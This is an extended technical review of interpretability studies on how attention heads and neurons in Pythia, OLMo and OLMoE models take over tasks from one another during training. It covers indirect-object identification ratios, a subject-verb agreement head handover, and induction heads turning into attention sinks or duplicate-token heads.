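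The test for the detection ratio is looser still. The researchers chose a simple criterion because the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads can be spread widely through the model. Suppose a quarter of all heads have an above-average induction score, another quarter have an above-average duplicate-token score, and the two scores are unrelated. Then 44% of heads would pass on at least one score. If the effect on the S-inhibition heads were spread evenly over all heads, the detection ratio would also be 44%, even if none of those heads detected anything. A measured ratio of 55% would be only slightly better. The inspection by hand makes such an extreme case unlikely, but a baseline would settle the question, such as one made by shuffling the scores among the heads many times and recomputing the ratio each time.

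Tigges and colleagues accept that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that the ratios remain comparable over time because they applied the same thresholds at every checkpoint. This lets them detect a change that moves heads across a threshold, but not one in which a head starts doing something different and still passes.

### Changes the ratios can miss

The output ratio adds name movers and copy suppression heads together, although they solve the last step in different ways. If A's effect at the early checkpoint in the table fell to 0.1 while C's rose from 0.4 to 1.3, the model would rely mainly on lowering "John" instead of copying "Mary". Yet if A still passed the copying test, the output ratio would remain 2.0/2.5, or 80%. The steering ratio wouldn't reveal the shift either, because it measures shares of the effect on the name movers, however little they contribute to the answer.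 A separate output ratio for each type of head would reveal it.

The detection ratio has a similar weakness. Pythia-160m's final circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the circuits of the larger models do. A duplicate-token head finds the first "John" directly, while an induction head relies on a previous-token head. Both detect that the name has occurred before, so Tigges and colleagues reasonably treat the difference as small. But the ratio counts the two types together, so it would stay level if a model switched methods during training.

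A third change could happen inside the S-inhibition heads, whose output gives the name movers both the position of the repeated name and its identity. In GPT-2 small, position matters more. If identity mattered more at some checkpoint, the heads would still pass the test, because it requires only that removing the position information does some harm. If the heads stopped using position altogether, they would fail and the steering ratio would drop, but a partial shift would change neither the test result nor the ratio.

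*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a model of IOI that could detect such a shift. The model treats position and identity as separate variables, each set to 1 if unchanged and −1 if reversed, and predicts the logit difference from both. Fitting such a model at each checkpoint would show whether the balance between the two variables had changed.

The balance matters because a model can use identity without detecting repetition. At the final "to", a head could attend to the name just before "gave", read "John" directly from that token's encoding, and steer the name movers away from it. This head would be suppressing the most recent name, a rule that gives the right answer on every ordinary IOI prompt. A model could shift partly towards this rule without lowering the detection ratio. The token's encoding doesn't come from a head, so it isn't in the ratio's denominator,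 and the induction heads could keep a large share of the total even as that total shrinks.

Changing the prompts would distinguish the two rules. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated "Mary", GPT-2 small made many more errors, as expected of a model that detects repeated names. A model that suppressed the most recent name should be largely unaffected, because "John" would still be the most recent name before "gave". Running these prompts at successive checkpoints would take little compute and would test the algorithm without the need to classify any heads.

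Averages over prompts can hide differences too. The prompts for the Pythia test came from a generator with 15 sentence templates. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares the circuits for two templates in a Pythia model and finds that head L4 H5 responds to the repeated name in both. In one, the head also responds to a repeated "to", a sign that the indirect object comes next, and sends this information through L6 H5 to later layers. A single ratio for all prompts can't distinguish a head that detects a repeated name from one that also detects a repeated preposition.

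### The part of the computation outside the classes

If a ratio is 60%, unclassified heads account for the other 40% of the effect, and what those heads do could change completely while the ratio stayed the same. The known route through the circuit is also less complete as a whole than any single ratio suggests. If the steering and detection ratios were both 60%, the route from repetition detectors to name movers would account for very roughly 36% (0.6 × 0.6) of the heads' influence on the name movers, though the ratios don't strictly multiply.

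GPT-2 small provides some evidence that the unexplained part matters. Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, later tested the published circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces activations with ones from other prompts wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. When the test preserved only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads, the model kept 22% of its logit difference, give or take 64 percentage points. He called the measurements extremely noisy, so the 22% is weak evidence. His best guess was that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and are hard to describe briefly.

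The denominators also leave out the MLPs. This is a limited problem, because only heads move information between positions, so whatever the model knows at "to" about the earlier names must have arrived through some head. Path patching also includes what the MLPs do with a head's output on its way to the receiver. But an MLP might start to do part of the processing that a head used to do, and path patching would still attribute the result to the head. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could not do IOI at all when they removed every MLP after the first layer, but they left the role of the MLPs to future work.

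### Which checkpoints and tasks the result covers

The measurements start when every type of head is present, so they don't show how the model handled IOI before that. Just before Pythia models learn a task, they often score below zero on it, which means they give the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Tigges and colleagues noticed this but didn't explain it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied it on IOI in *Copying Before Suppression*. They found that the models favour the repeated name for a short period early in training, even as their predictions of ordinary text keep improving.

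Dahiya and Blondin attribute this to a temporary imbalance between two computations. In Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, they copied one head's mature weights into the early checkpoint. This alone recovered 35% to 68% of the total improvement in the logit difference by the end of training. They saw related reversals in other Pythia sizes, in two independently trained GPT-2 models, and in OLMo. So the stability that the three ratios measure begins only after a period when the model's internal balance favoured the opposite answer.

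Tigges and colleagues state the other restrictions themselves. They ran the test on one task, in one family of models that share an architecture and a training setup, so the stability could be peculiar to Pythia. They had to choose tasks that small models can do, and they think it quite possible that results would differ on harder tasks. IOI has few good solutions, since the model has to work out which of two names to avoid. A task with many workable solutions would give training more chances to replace one algorithm with another.

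## Subject-verb agreement: one head takes over from two others

Yao and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to subject-verb agreement before and after a change. The IOI ratios don't show this, because they give only the share of an effect that comes from each type of head. Yao and colleagues ran the same causal test on every head at several checkpoints, in Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter model, and in ten training runs of Pythia-410m. The ten runs have the same design but different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training text. Nine come from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained extra copies of the smaller Pythia models for *PolyPythias* to find out which results depend on chance.

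### The agreement gap, necessity and sufficiency

Each test item is a pair of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". The subjects are people, and each opening contains a distractor, a later noun that may differ from the subject in number. A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct verb above the incorrect one for both openings, so a model that always ranks "is" above "are" scores zero.

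In each pair, one sentence is the base and the other is the source. The agreement gap is the average difference between two log probabilities:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{verb that fits the base}) - \log p(\text{verb that fits the source})\right]$$

The gap should be positive when the model reads the base sentence ($G_b$) and negative when it reads the source sentence ($G_s$). At the end of training, these gaps in Pythia-1b were 3.48 and −3.48, respectively. A gap of 3.48 means the right verb is about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

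Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears when researchers replace a component's activation with its average. Sufficiency measures how far the model's preference moves towards the other verb when they replace the activation with the one from the source sentence:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{avg}}}{G_b} \qquad\qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_b - G_s}$$

For example, averaging the output of head L13 H7 in the final Pythia-1b reduced the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, so the head is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48, or 67%, necessary. Swapping its output changed the gap to −1.25, so it is (3.48 + 1.25)/6.96, or 68%, sufficient. When the gaps are this symmetrical, swapping a component that is 50% sufficient brings the gap to about zero, and swapping one that is more sufficient reverses its sign. On average, then, swapping this one head makes the model favor "are" after "The key to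 the cabinet".

### Accuracy settles early

At steps 256 and 512, the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject was. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the median accuracy of the ten 410m runs was 96.9%. By the end of training it had fallen to 91.7%, while the median gap had barely changed, from 3.35 to 3.39.

Pythia-1b followed the same course, with accuracy falling from 99.0% to 94.8% (from two errors to ten on a test of 192 pairs). All ten errors at the end involve a distractor that differs in number from the subject. This small decline could mean that the distractor misleads the later computation more easily. Swapping activations between the two sentences of a pair can't test that, because both contain the same distractor.

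### The handover in Pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, three heads account for most of the effect at every checkpoint from step 2,000 on.

| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% | 80–84% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 87% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 82% |
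| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 81% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 77% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 85% |

L15 H7 and L15 H2 carried the subject's number early in training. By step 18,000, after about 38 billion tokens, L13 H7 had the largest share, and it kept the largest share to the end. The sum of the heads' scores stayed between 77% and 87% during this change, although the scores need not add up exactly because heads can interact.

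Nobody has reported this kind of before-and-after causal test for the exchange of successor heads in Pythia-160m. The change is also hard to explain as noise, because it is large, it continues in the same direction over six checkpoints, and no head outside these three scored above 8% at any of them.

Such a clear handover is surprising because Tigges and colleagues had described this task as depending mainly on MLPs. Their description may be fair as a count of components, since few heads take part. But at least one head still has to carry the grammatical number from "keys" to the end of the sentence, and in the final Pythia-1b, a single head carries most of that information.

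### Do other training runs show the same handover?

None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. This overstates the turnover, because the third-ranked head often does very little. In Pythia-1b, it scored 7.2% at step 2,000 and 6.4% at the end, so a small shift among minor heads could have changed the list.

The leading head is a better guide. It changed in Pythia-1b and in six of the ten 410m runs. In one of the four runs where it stayed the same, L19 H15 scored 89.9% at step 2,000 and 80.7% at the end. Two of the six runs where it changed had severe disturbances in training. Without those two, the leading head changed in four of eight 410m runs, so a change is common but not inevitable.

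The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of the undisturbed runs, as in Pythia-1b, and in a later layer in the fourth. The comparison uses only the start and end of training, so a head that lost the lead and regained it would count as stable.

### Fewer neurons, and mostly the same ones

While the heads changed, the set of neurons that prepared the signal at the subject became much smaller. Yao and colleagues found these neurons with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies a neuron's activation by the slope of the agreement gap with respect to that activation. RelP computes the slope in a copy of the model that replaces the nonlinear parts with linear approximations.

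A RelP score is an estimate, so the researchers also intervened on the top-ranked neurons together. They looked for the smallest set that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. To save compute, they tested only set sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the neuron counts are approximate.

| Run | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
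|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410m, median of the eight undisturbed runs | 473 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| 410m, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410m, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Most of the decline in the neuron count came before step 18,000, long after accuracy had stopped improving. In Pythia-1b the count then doubled between steps 18,000 and 50,000, and two of the undisturbed 410m runs ended with more neurons than they had at step 18,000. But every undisturbed run ended with far fewer than it had at step 2,000.

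Pythia-1b kept many of the same neurons through the change of leading head. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, when L15 H7 still led, and 18 of those 21 were in the final set of 31.

For each 410m run, the researchers counted the neurons that were in the set at every checkpoint examined after step 8,000 and divided that count by the size of the run's smallest set. The median across runs was 85%. This measure ignores neurons that join later, so it gives higher values than the Jaccard overlap would. For Pythia-1b, the Jaccard overlap between the sets at step 18,000 and at the end of training is 18/34, or 0.53.

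### Two runs with loss spikes

The disturbed runs are seeds 3 and 4 of the 410m model, which van der Wal and colleagues had already identified as the only outliers among 50 Pythia runs of various sizes. Both had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the error that training is meant to reduce) and ended with unusually low accuracy on standard benchmarks.

The number of agreement neurons rose sharply when these setbacks occurred, at about step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. In seed 3, none of the 12 agreement neurons present at step 50,000 were in the final set of 30. In seed 4, only one of the 35 present at that step was in the final set. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability to do the task and had to relearn it, with little training left for the set to shrink again.

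Seed 3 kept its ability throughout, even though its most important neurons changed completely, so the change could not be detected from its accuracy. The two runs also make the overlaps in the other runs more convincing, because they show that the same method finds almost no overlap when a model replaces its neurons.

### Which head the neurons feed

In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues connected the two changes by measuring how much of each neuron's effect passes through each head. At every checkpoint they took the 32 neurons with the highest RelP scores at each of three positions: the subject, the preposition and the last word, where the model predicts the verb. For a neuron at the subject or preposition, the procedure was as follows:

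1. Swap the neuron's activation for the one from the source sentence and measure its sufficiency.
2. Make the same swap while holding what the head receives from that position at its value for the base sentence.
3. Subtract the sufficiency in step 2 from that in step 1.

The difference is the part of the effect that passes through the head. If a neuron is 4% sufficient on its own but only 1% sufficient when L13 H7 can't receive the change, then 3 of the 4 percentage points pass through L13 H7. For neurons at the last word, the researchers reversed the procedure. They swapped the head's output, then restored the neuron's original activation to see how much of the head's effect disappeared.

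Early in training, the effect passed mainly through L15 H7. Neurons in layers before L13 then began to act through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end most neurons at all three positions were connected mainly to L13 H7.

This could be because L13 H7 learned to use a signal that the neurons were already writing to the residual stream, or because the neurons started to write it differently. The procedure measures effects, not weights, so it can't distinguish the two. It also compares only L13 H7 with L15 H7 and leaves out L15 H2, which by the end was the stronger of the two layer-15 heads.

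### The final circuit

For the last checkpoint of Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of one head and 18 neurons. They found 21 candidate neurons, partly with RelP and partly by looking for neurons that write along the model's number direction, then removed the three that mattered least. They acknowledge that this involved judgement calls and that a smaller or better circuit may exist.

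| Part | Position | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 | subject | respond to plural nouns |
| L13 H7 | last word | carries the number from the subject |
| Three neurons in layer 14 | last word | raise the right verb form |
| Five neurons in layers 14 and 15 | last word | lower the right verb form |

The ten subject neurons detect plurals. For example, one neuron in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on both singular nouns and non-nouns. The model seems to represent a singular subject here mostly by the absence of a plural signal.

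Each of the eight neurons at the last word responds either to singular subjects or to plural ones. Three are in the helpful group, including one that raises "are", "were" and "have" after a plural subject and another that raises "is", "was" and "has" after a singular one. The other five reduce the model's preference for the right form, and averaging their activations increased the gap by about 25%. The researchers kept these five because they wanted to describe the mechanism, not just find the parts that help.

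Averaging all 19 components reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, which makes the circuit 78% necessary. Swapping them changed the gap to −2.29, which makes it 83% sufficient. A set containing L13 H7 and every neuron in the relevant layers and positions was 83% necessary and 88% sufficient, but it has about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit. The circuit's 18 neurons account for nearly all the effect of the neurons in that set.

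The set leaves out the layer 0 MLP because averaging its output at the subject damages the model's predictions much more broadly. This MLP may build the number signal that the circuit then strengthens and carries. The set also leaves out L15 H2 and the neurons at the preposition, which both carry some of the signal, so the circuit is one main route rather than the whole mechanism.

For this task, L13 H7 works as a one-dimensional channel. Its value output is a list of 256 numbers, and the researchers trained distributed alignment search to find the single direction in it that best controls the verb. Swapping the output along that direction alone was 71% sufficient, slightly more than the 68% for swapping the whole output. Swapping everything except that direction had almost no effect.

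The circuit also worked on sentences that weren't used to find it. On 80 examples from Wikipedia, it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, and it did about as well on sentences with relative clauses, such as "The guard that liked the doctor". But an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced sufficiency to 42%. Some of the neurons at the last word may work only when that word is a noun, and others may take over when it is an adverb.

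### Did the algorithm stay the same?

Yao and colleagues say that any agreement circuit must at least detect and store the subject's number, move it to the last word, and use it there to choose the verb. The final circuit fits this description well. The early one probably does too, but they did not analyze it in as much detail, so the evidence varies from step to step.

The evidence that the algorithm persisted is strongest for transport. At step 2,000, L15 H7 and L15 H2 took nearly all their number information directly from the subject. The researchers measured how neurons respond to singular and plural nouns only at the end of training, so the only evidence for detection is that many of the later neurons already mattered at step 2,000. Those neurons were part of a set of 555, and the others in that set could have responded to something less general than plural nouns.

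The transport step also became more complicated. At step 18,000, L13 H7 took about an eighth as much number information from the preposition as from the subject. By the end, it took about half as much. The two sentences in a pair have the same preposition, so any difference at that position must have come from the subject through another head. More of the signal was therefore reaching L13 H7 indirectly, through the preposition.

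The last step may have changed more, because all models in the *Pythia* suite compute a layer's attention and MLP in parallel. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an earlier model built with the same software library, gives the formula:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(x))$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and each $\text{LN}$ is a normalisation that rescales it. The MLP receives $x$ without the attention output. Layer 15 is the last of Pythia-1b's 16 layers, so, as with L11 H0 in Pythia-160m, no neuron could receive the output of L15 H7 or L15 H2. Their outputs contributed directly to the verbs' scores, apart from a final normalisation.

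L13 H7, by contrast, is followed by two more layers, which contain the eight neurons at the last word. The later route therefore seems to have an extra stage, in which neurons process the number signal before it affects the verb. This is an inference from the architecture, not a finding of Yao and colleagues, but their neuron scores are consistent with it. The ratio of the highest RelP score at the last word to the highest at the subject rose from about 0.2 at step 2,000 to 1.7 by the end.

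The early model could still have had a weak version of this stage. Heads in layers 7 and 9 each scored about 4% at step 2,000, and later neurons could have used their output. The final model doesn't depend entirely on the extra stage either, because L13 H7 can also affect the verb scores directly. One way to measure the stage would be to swap the output of L13 H7 while holding the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 fixed at the last word. The drop in the effect would measure how much of it passes through neurons.

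The 410m runs suggest that adding such a stage is not a general pattern. The last of these models' 24 layers is layer 23. In seeds 2 and 9, the leading head was in layer 23 at step 2,000 and in an earlier layer at the end, which would have allowed the same addition. But in the four runs that kept their leading head, it was in layer 22 or earlier from the start, so neurons in later layers could always have used its output. In seed 3, the leading head was in layer 23 at both points, so no neuron could have used its output.

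Pythia-1b probably kept its broad algorithm of detecting, transporting and using the subject's number when the leading head changed. The details of the algorithm probably did change, since the final model sends more of the signal through the preposition and appears to process it further before choosing the verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit served as a scaffold for the later one, which would explain why so many neurons stayed while the route changed. Applying their analysis of the final circuit to the model at step 2,000 would show how much the two circuits have in common beyond those neurons.

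## Induction: which heads leave, which join and what becomes of those that leave

Induction heads can lose their attention pattern during training, and some still matter for induction after losing it. The evidence comes from *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a June 2026 preprint by the same Xu who compared attention patterns with ablation results on IOI and greater-than. It follows Pythia-1b, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B through training. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer uses eight of its 64 alternative MLPs for any one token, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. Pythia-1b has 128 attention heads, and the other two have 256 each.

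### The selectivity score

Xu tests the models on 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each sequence has the form filler, A, B, more filler, A, so the only clue that B comes next is the earlier pair. The screen looks at the second A and measures how much attention each head pays to B, relative to a baseline. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, gives the formula:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to } B}{1/(T-k)}$$

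Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the sequence (256) and $k$ is the number of target positions (one), so the baseline is the attention each of 255 positions would get if attention were spread evenly among them.

The scores probably come from a slightly different calculation than the printed formula, which can't give a value above 255. Xu reports 585 for one head and nearly 100 million for another, which attends almost entirely to the previous token. Dividing by the head's actual average attention to the other positions would allow such values. A head counts as an induction head if it scores at least 50, which requires at least about 16% of its attention to be on B if the scores were calculated this way, or about 20% under the printed formula.

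Xu chose the threshold of 50 on Pythia-410m, where ablating all 11 heads above it reduced accuracy (the share of sequences for which the model's top prediction is B) to zero. In the final Pythia-1b, ablating the three heads above 50 lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and also ablating three that scored between 30 and 50 lowered it to 0.05%. In OLMo, ablating two heads above 100 was enough to reach the same level. In OLMoE, the same four heads pass at 30 and at 50. The choice of threshold therefore affects the number of induction heads much more in Pythia-1b than in OLMoE.

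Few heads are likely to pass the threshold by chance. At five Pythia-1b checkpoints, Xu also scored attention to randomly chosen positions, and 99% of those scores were below about 2.

### Tracing the final heads backward hides the ones that left

A natural way to study how a circuit develops is to find its heads at the end of training and plot their scores at earlier checkpoints. This leaves out any head that scored high early but later stopped showing the induction pattern, so the circuit seems only to grow.

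*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) includes a plot of this kind for models with 3 billion parameters, following the twelve heads that score highest on induction at the end of training. In a model deepened during training by copying layers, most of these heads descend from early induction heads, but two began with low scores and developed later. The plot can show heads that joined late, like these two, but not early heads that dropped out.

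Xu instead screened every head at every checkpoint. The first heads passed at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia-1b, at about 10 billion in OLMo and by 20 billion in OLMoE, whose earliest published checkpoint is at that point. Their overlap with the heads that passed at the end was 0.33 in Pythia-1b, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. These overlaps and the heads that Xu names imply the following counts:

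| Model | First circuit | Stayed | Left | Joined | Final circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2/7 |

In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens, L7 H15 and L6 H1, fell from scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training, while L9 H8 rose from 25 to 165. The evidence from Pythia-1b is more mixed. L7 H0 was absent from the first circuit and ended at 113, so it clearly joined. But L5 H7 fell from 164 to about the threshold, so whether it left depends on where the threshold is set. Xu reports that the overlaps stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

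Comparing OLMo's first and last circuits shows only added heads, but at least one other head may have joined and left in between, which this comparison would miss. At least three heads passed the screen at 23 billion tokens, but according to another of Xu's tables, the screen did not find all three final heads until the last checkpoint. If both figures are right, at least one of the heads that passed at 23 billion tokens later dropped out.

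### Most of the final heads arrive early

Xu also reports that the screen finds two-thirds of the final heads within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. In Pythia-1b, this figure and the overlap of a third describe the same checkpoint. Five heads pass the screen at 6 billion tokens, and two of them are among the final three, which gives the two-thirds. The overlap is lower because it divides those two heads by all six heads that appear in either the early or the final set, including the three early heads that will leave and the final head not yet found.

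Searching an early checkpoint can save compute and find most of the eventual induction heads, but it is a poor way to predict which of the heads found there will still be induction heads later. The last of the final induction heads can also appear late, at about 80 billion tokens in Pythia-1b, 1,677 billion in OLMoE and 3,048 billion, the end of training, in OLMo.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights add up to one, so it must attend to something even when no token is relevant. In trained models, many heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink.

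By the end of training, 58% of the heads in Pythia-1b, 76% in OLMoE and 81% in OLMo were sinks, meaning they gave the first token at least 30 times the baseline attention. In OLMo, the share jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens. Sinks appeared first in the middle layers and never in the first two. Xu found no head that became a sink and later stopped being one, whereas some heads that performed induction later stopped doing so.

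An induction head that turns into a sink is therefore doing what most heads in the model eventually do. But sinks can spread without displacing induction heads. OLMo ended up with the largest share of sinks, yet its first induction head kept its pattern throughout.

Heads also joined and left other functions, mostly in OLMoE. Of the 37 OLMoE heads that attended mainly to the current token at first, 22 later stopped doing so, and 29 others started. The two dense models (those with a single MLP in each layer) had few such changes among current-token or previous-token heads.

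### What happens when the departed heads are ablated

A head can lose its induction pattern and still contribute to induction in some other way. Xu tested this in Pythia-1b and OLMoE by ablating the departed heads (setting their outputs to zero), both when the first circuit appeared and at the end of training. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers, using four to eight random draws. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with a dash where the paper gives no figure.

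| Ablated heads | Pattern at the end | First circuit | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b, three that left | attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia-1b, final circuit | induction | — | −3.8 |
| OLMoE, three that left | one sink, two duplicate-token heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, L10 H2 alone | attention sink | — | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, L6 H1 alone | duplicate token | — | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, late joiners | induction | −1.7 | −4.3 |
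| OLMoE, L3 H15 alone | duplicate token | — | −3.2 |

All three heads that left Pythia-1b's circuit became attention sinks. Ablating them lowered performance by 10.2 points early in training but made almost no difference at the end, when it raised performance by 0.3 points, or six sequences out of 2,000. OLMoE's L10 H2 also became a sink, and the effect of ablating it was within the range produced by random ablations.

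L7 H15 and L6 H1, the strongest heads in OLMoE's first circuit, stopped attending from the second A to B and began attending to the first A, as duplicate-token heads do. Ablating L6 H1 at the end of training lowered the model's accuracy of 4.8% by 3.1 points, or about two-thirds. A researcher who relied on the induction screen would have concluded that L6 H1 no longer took part.

L3 H15 was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never scored above 1 on induction, so the screen would never have included it. Yet ablating it lowered the model's induction performance by 3.2 points, while ablating random heads in the same layer lowered it by about 0.5. A head can therefore leave the list of induction heads, or never join it, and still be part of the circuit.

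The heads that joined the OLMoE circuit late are the best evidence that new heads took over some of the computation. Ablating them caused a 1.7-point drop when the first circuit appeared and a 4.3-point drop at the end of training, so their contribution grew. The Pythia-1b results provide less evidence about replacement because Xu doesn't report the effect of ablating the final circuit at the earlier checkpoint.

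### What a duplicate-token head could contribute to induction

Xu describes detecting an earlier occurrence as a step of the induction algorithm. But in the algorithm Olsson and colleagues described, the induction head relies on a previous-token head to find B, so no head has to attend from the second A to the first.

A duplicate-token head could help in a different way. If it copies the position of the first A to the second A, a later head can attend to the next position, where B is. The order of the layers in OLMoE permits this. L3 H15 comes before all four final induction heads, which are in layers 5, 7, 9 and 12, and L6 H1 comes before three of them. But Xu did not trace the connections between these heads, and the ablation results would look much the same if the duplicate-token heads signalled only that the text was repeating and later components then copied more strongly.

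Because of this uncertainty, it is unclear whether OLMoE kept the same algorithm. The model still uses the route through previous-token heads at the end of training, since ablating eight of them lowered accuracy from 4.8% to 0.3%. But if it came to rely more on position when L6 H1 changed its pattern, the algorithm changed along with the heads. L3 H15 had its duplicate-token pattern from the first checkpoint, so a route based on position could also have existed all along. Path patching from L3 H15 and L6 H1 to the induction heads, early and late in training, would help decide between these possibilities.

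### How much the ablation results can establish

The accuracy that Xu measures is low, and it fell during training. Ablation can't reduce a model's accuracy below zero, so Pythia-1b must have scored at least 10.2% when its first circuit appeared. By the end it scored 4.05%, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy by more than 4.05 points. The change in the effect of ablation from −10.2 to +0.3 points therefore exaggerates how much the departed heads' importance changed. The induction capability became weaker on this task, although Xu concludes that it stays stable while the heads change. Perhaps the models became less likely to copy in sequences of random tokens, which look nothing like ordinary text.

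Xu's evidence from real text comes only from the end of training. On web text where the correct next token had already appeared, ablating OLMoE's final circuit reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads in the same layers. Running an equivalent test at the earlier checkpoints would show whether the heads that left the circuit had mattered for real text too.

Random ablations can also have large effects on the synthetic task. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu ablated 11 random heads in the layers of Pythia-1b that contain heads with an induction pattern. Accuracy was 4.05% without ablation and ranged from 0.65% to 28.3% across eight random draws. An earlier draw had raised it to 36%. Xu looked for a cause but didn't find one. Removing the three departed heads has a much smaller effect, but if removing a head can both harm induction and reduce interference with it, that small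 effect could be the sum of two larger, opposite ones.

The finding that former induction heads still matter as duplicate-token heads rests mainly on L6 H1, because Xu doesn't report an ablation of L7 H15 alone. Ablating all three former induction heads in OLMoE lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, only 0.9 more than ablating L6 H1, although the effects of ablations don't simply add when accuracy is already close to zero. No other model had an induction head that became a duplicate-token head, so the change in OLMoE could be due to its mixture-of-experts design, its training data or chance.

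Each model also comes from a single training run. In Xu's experiments with a 51-million-parameter model, six runs with different random seeds learned the same retrieval task with different sets of heads. Which heads leave or join in the larger models would probably also differ between runs, and nobody has measured how much the overall turnover rate would vary.

The preprint's checkpoint counts and dates are inconsistent. It describes 30 runs, ten per model, but lists only 26 checkpoints: nine for Pythia-1b, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE. The list may be incomplete, because the results for one Pythia-1b head cover ten checkpoints and the text discusses an OLMoE checkpoint that isn't listed. But Xu also writes that OLMoE had only eight. One table has a final induction head passing in Pythia-1b at 0.5 billion tokens, while the turnover analysis starts at 6 billion, supposedly the first checkpoint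 at which any head passed.

None of these problems can easily explain why a head's score fell from 156 to 1. There is good evidence, at least in OLMoE, that strong induction heads lose their pattern, but much less evidence about what they contribute afterwards.

### A small model whose induction heads stayed the same

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trained small Pythia models from scratch and changed the data while the induction heads were forming, either by removing the training samples that contributed most to those heads or by repeating them. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has only 24 heads, the same heads continued to perform induction, and no others took it up. The changes to the data altered the strength of the induction heads by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

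In the 160-million-parameter model, by contrast, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 and the head stopped performing induction, while other heads became stronger. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models can redistribute a function among more heads, but they present this as an open question. The change in score seems to come from comparing runs on altered data with runs on the original data. If so, the result shows that the data can influence which head acquires a function, but it doesn't show whether a head loses that function later in the same run.

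The stable induction heads in the 14-million-parameter model don't contradict Xu's results, because the two studies cover different periods of training. Chen and colleagues followed that model to about step 3,000, or 6.3 billion tokens. Its induction heads formed between steps 1,200 and 2,000 and kept their function for about a thousand steps afterward. Xu's comparison starts at step 3,000 of Pythia-1b's training and covers the remaining 140,000 steps. Running Xu's screen on the later public checkpoints of Pythia-14m would show whether a model with so few heads also eventually replaces its induction heads.

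## Why a function can move between heads without a change in behaviour

Later components read only the sum of what the heads write, so behaviour can stay the same when one head contributes less and another contributes more. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation in finished models and found that several heads often share one function, and that later components make up for much of the loss when a head is ablated. But no experiment has yet shown that either fact causes turnover during training, and it is also unclear what makes a function start to move.

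### Several heads can perform the same function

GPT-2 small has more heads that can copy the right name than it needs for IOI. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the ablated model and identified the eight heads that now affected the output most, which they called backup name movers. Four of these closely resemble name movers even in the intact model, so they are spare copies of the same function. The other four behave differently. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mainly copies the first occurrence of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

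Redundancy of this kind can mislead researchers who study training. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one. A researcher who finds one circuit will see that it fully reproduces the behaviour. If that circuit later decays, the behaviour will seem to have continued without its mechanism, although the other circuit was there from the start.

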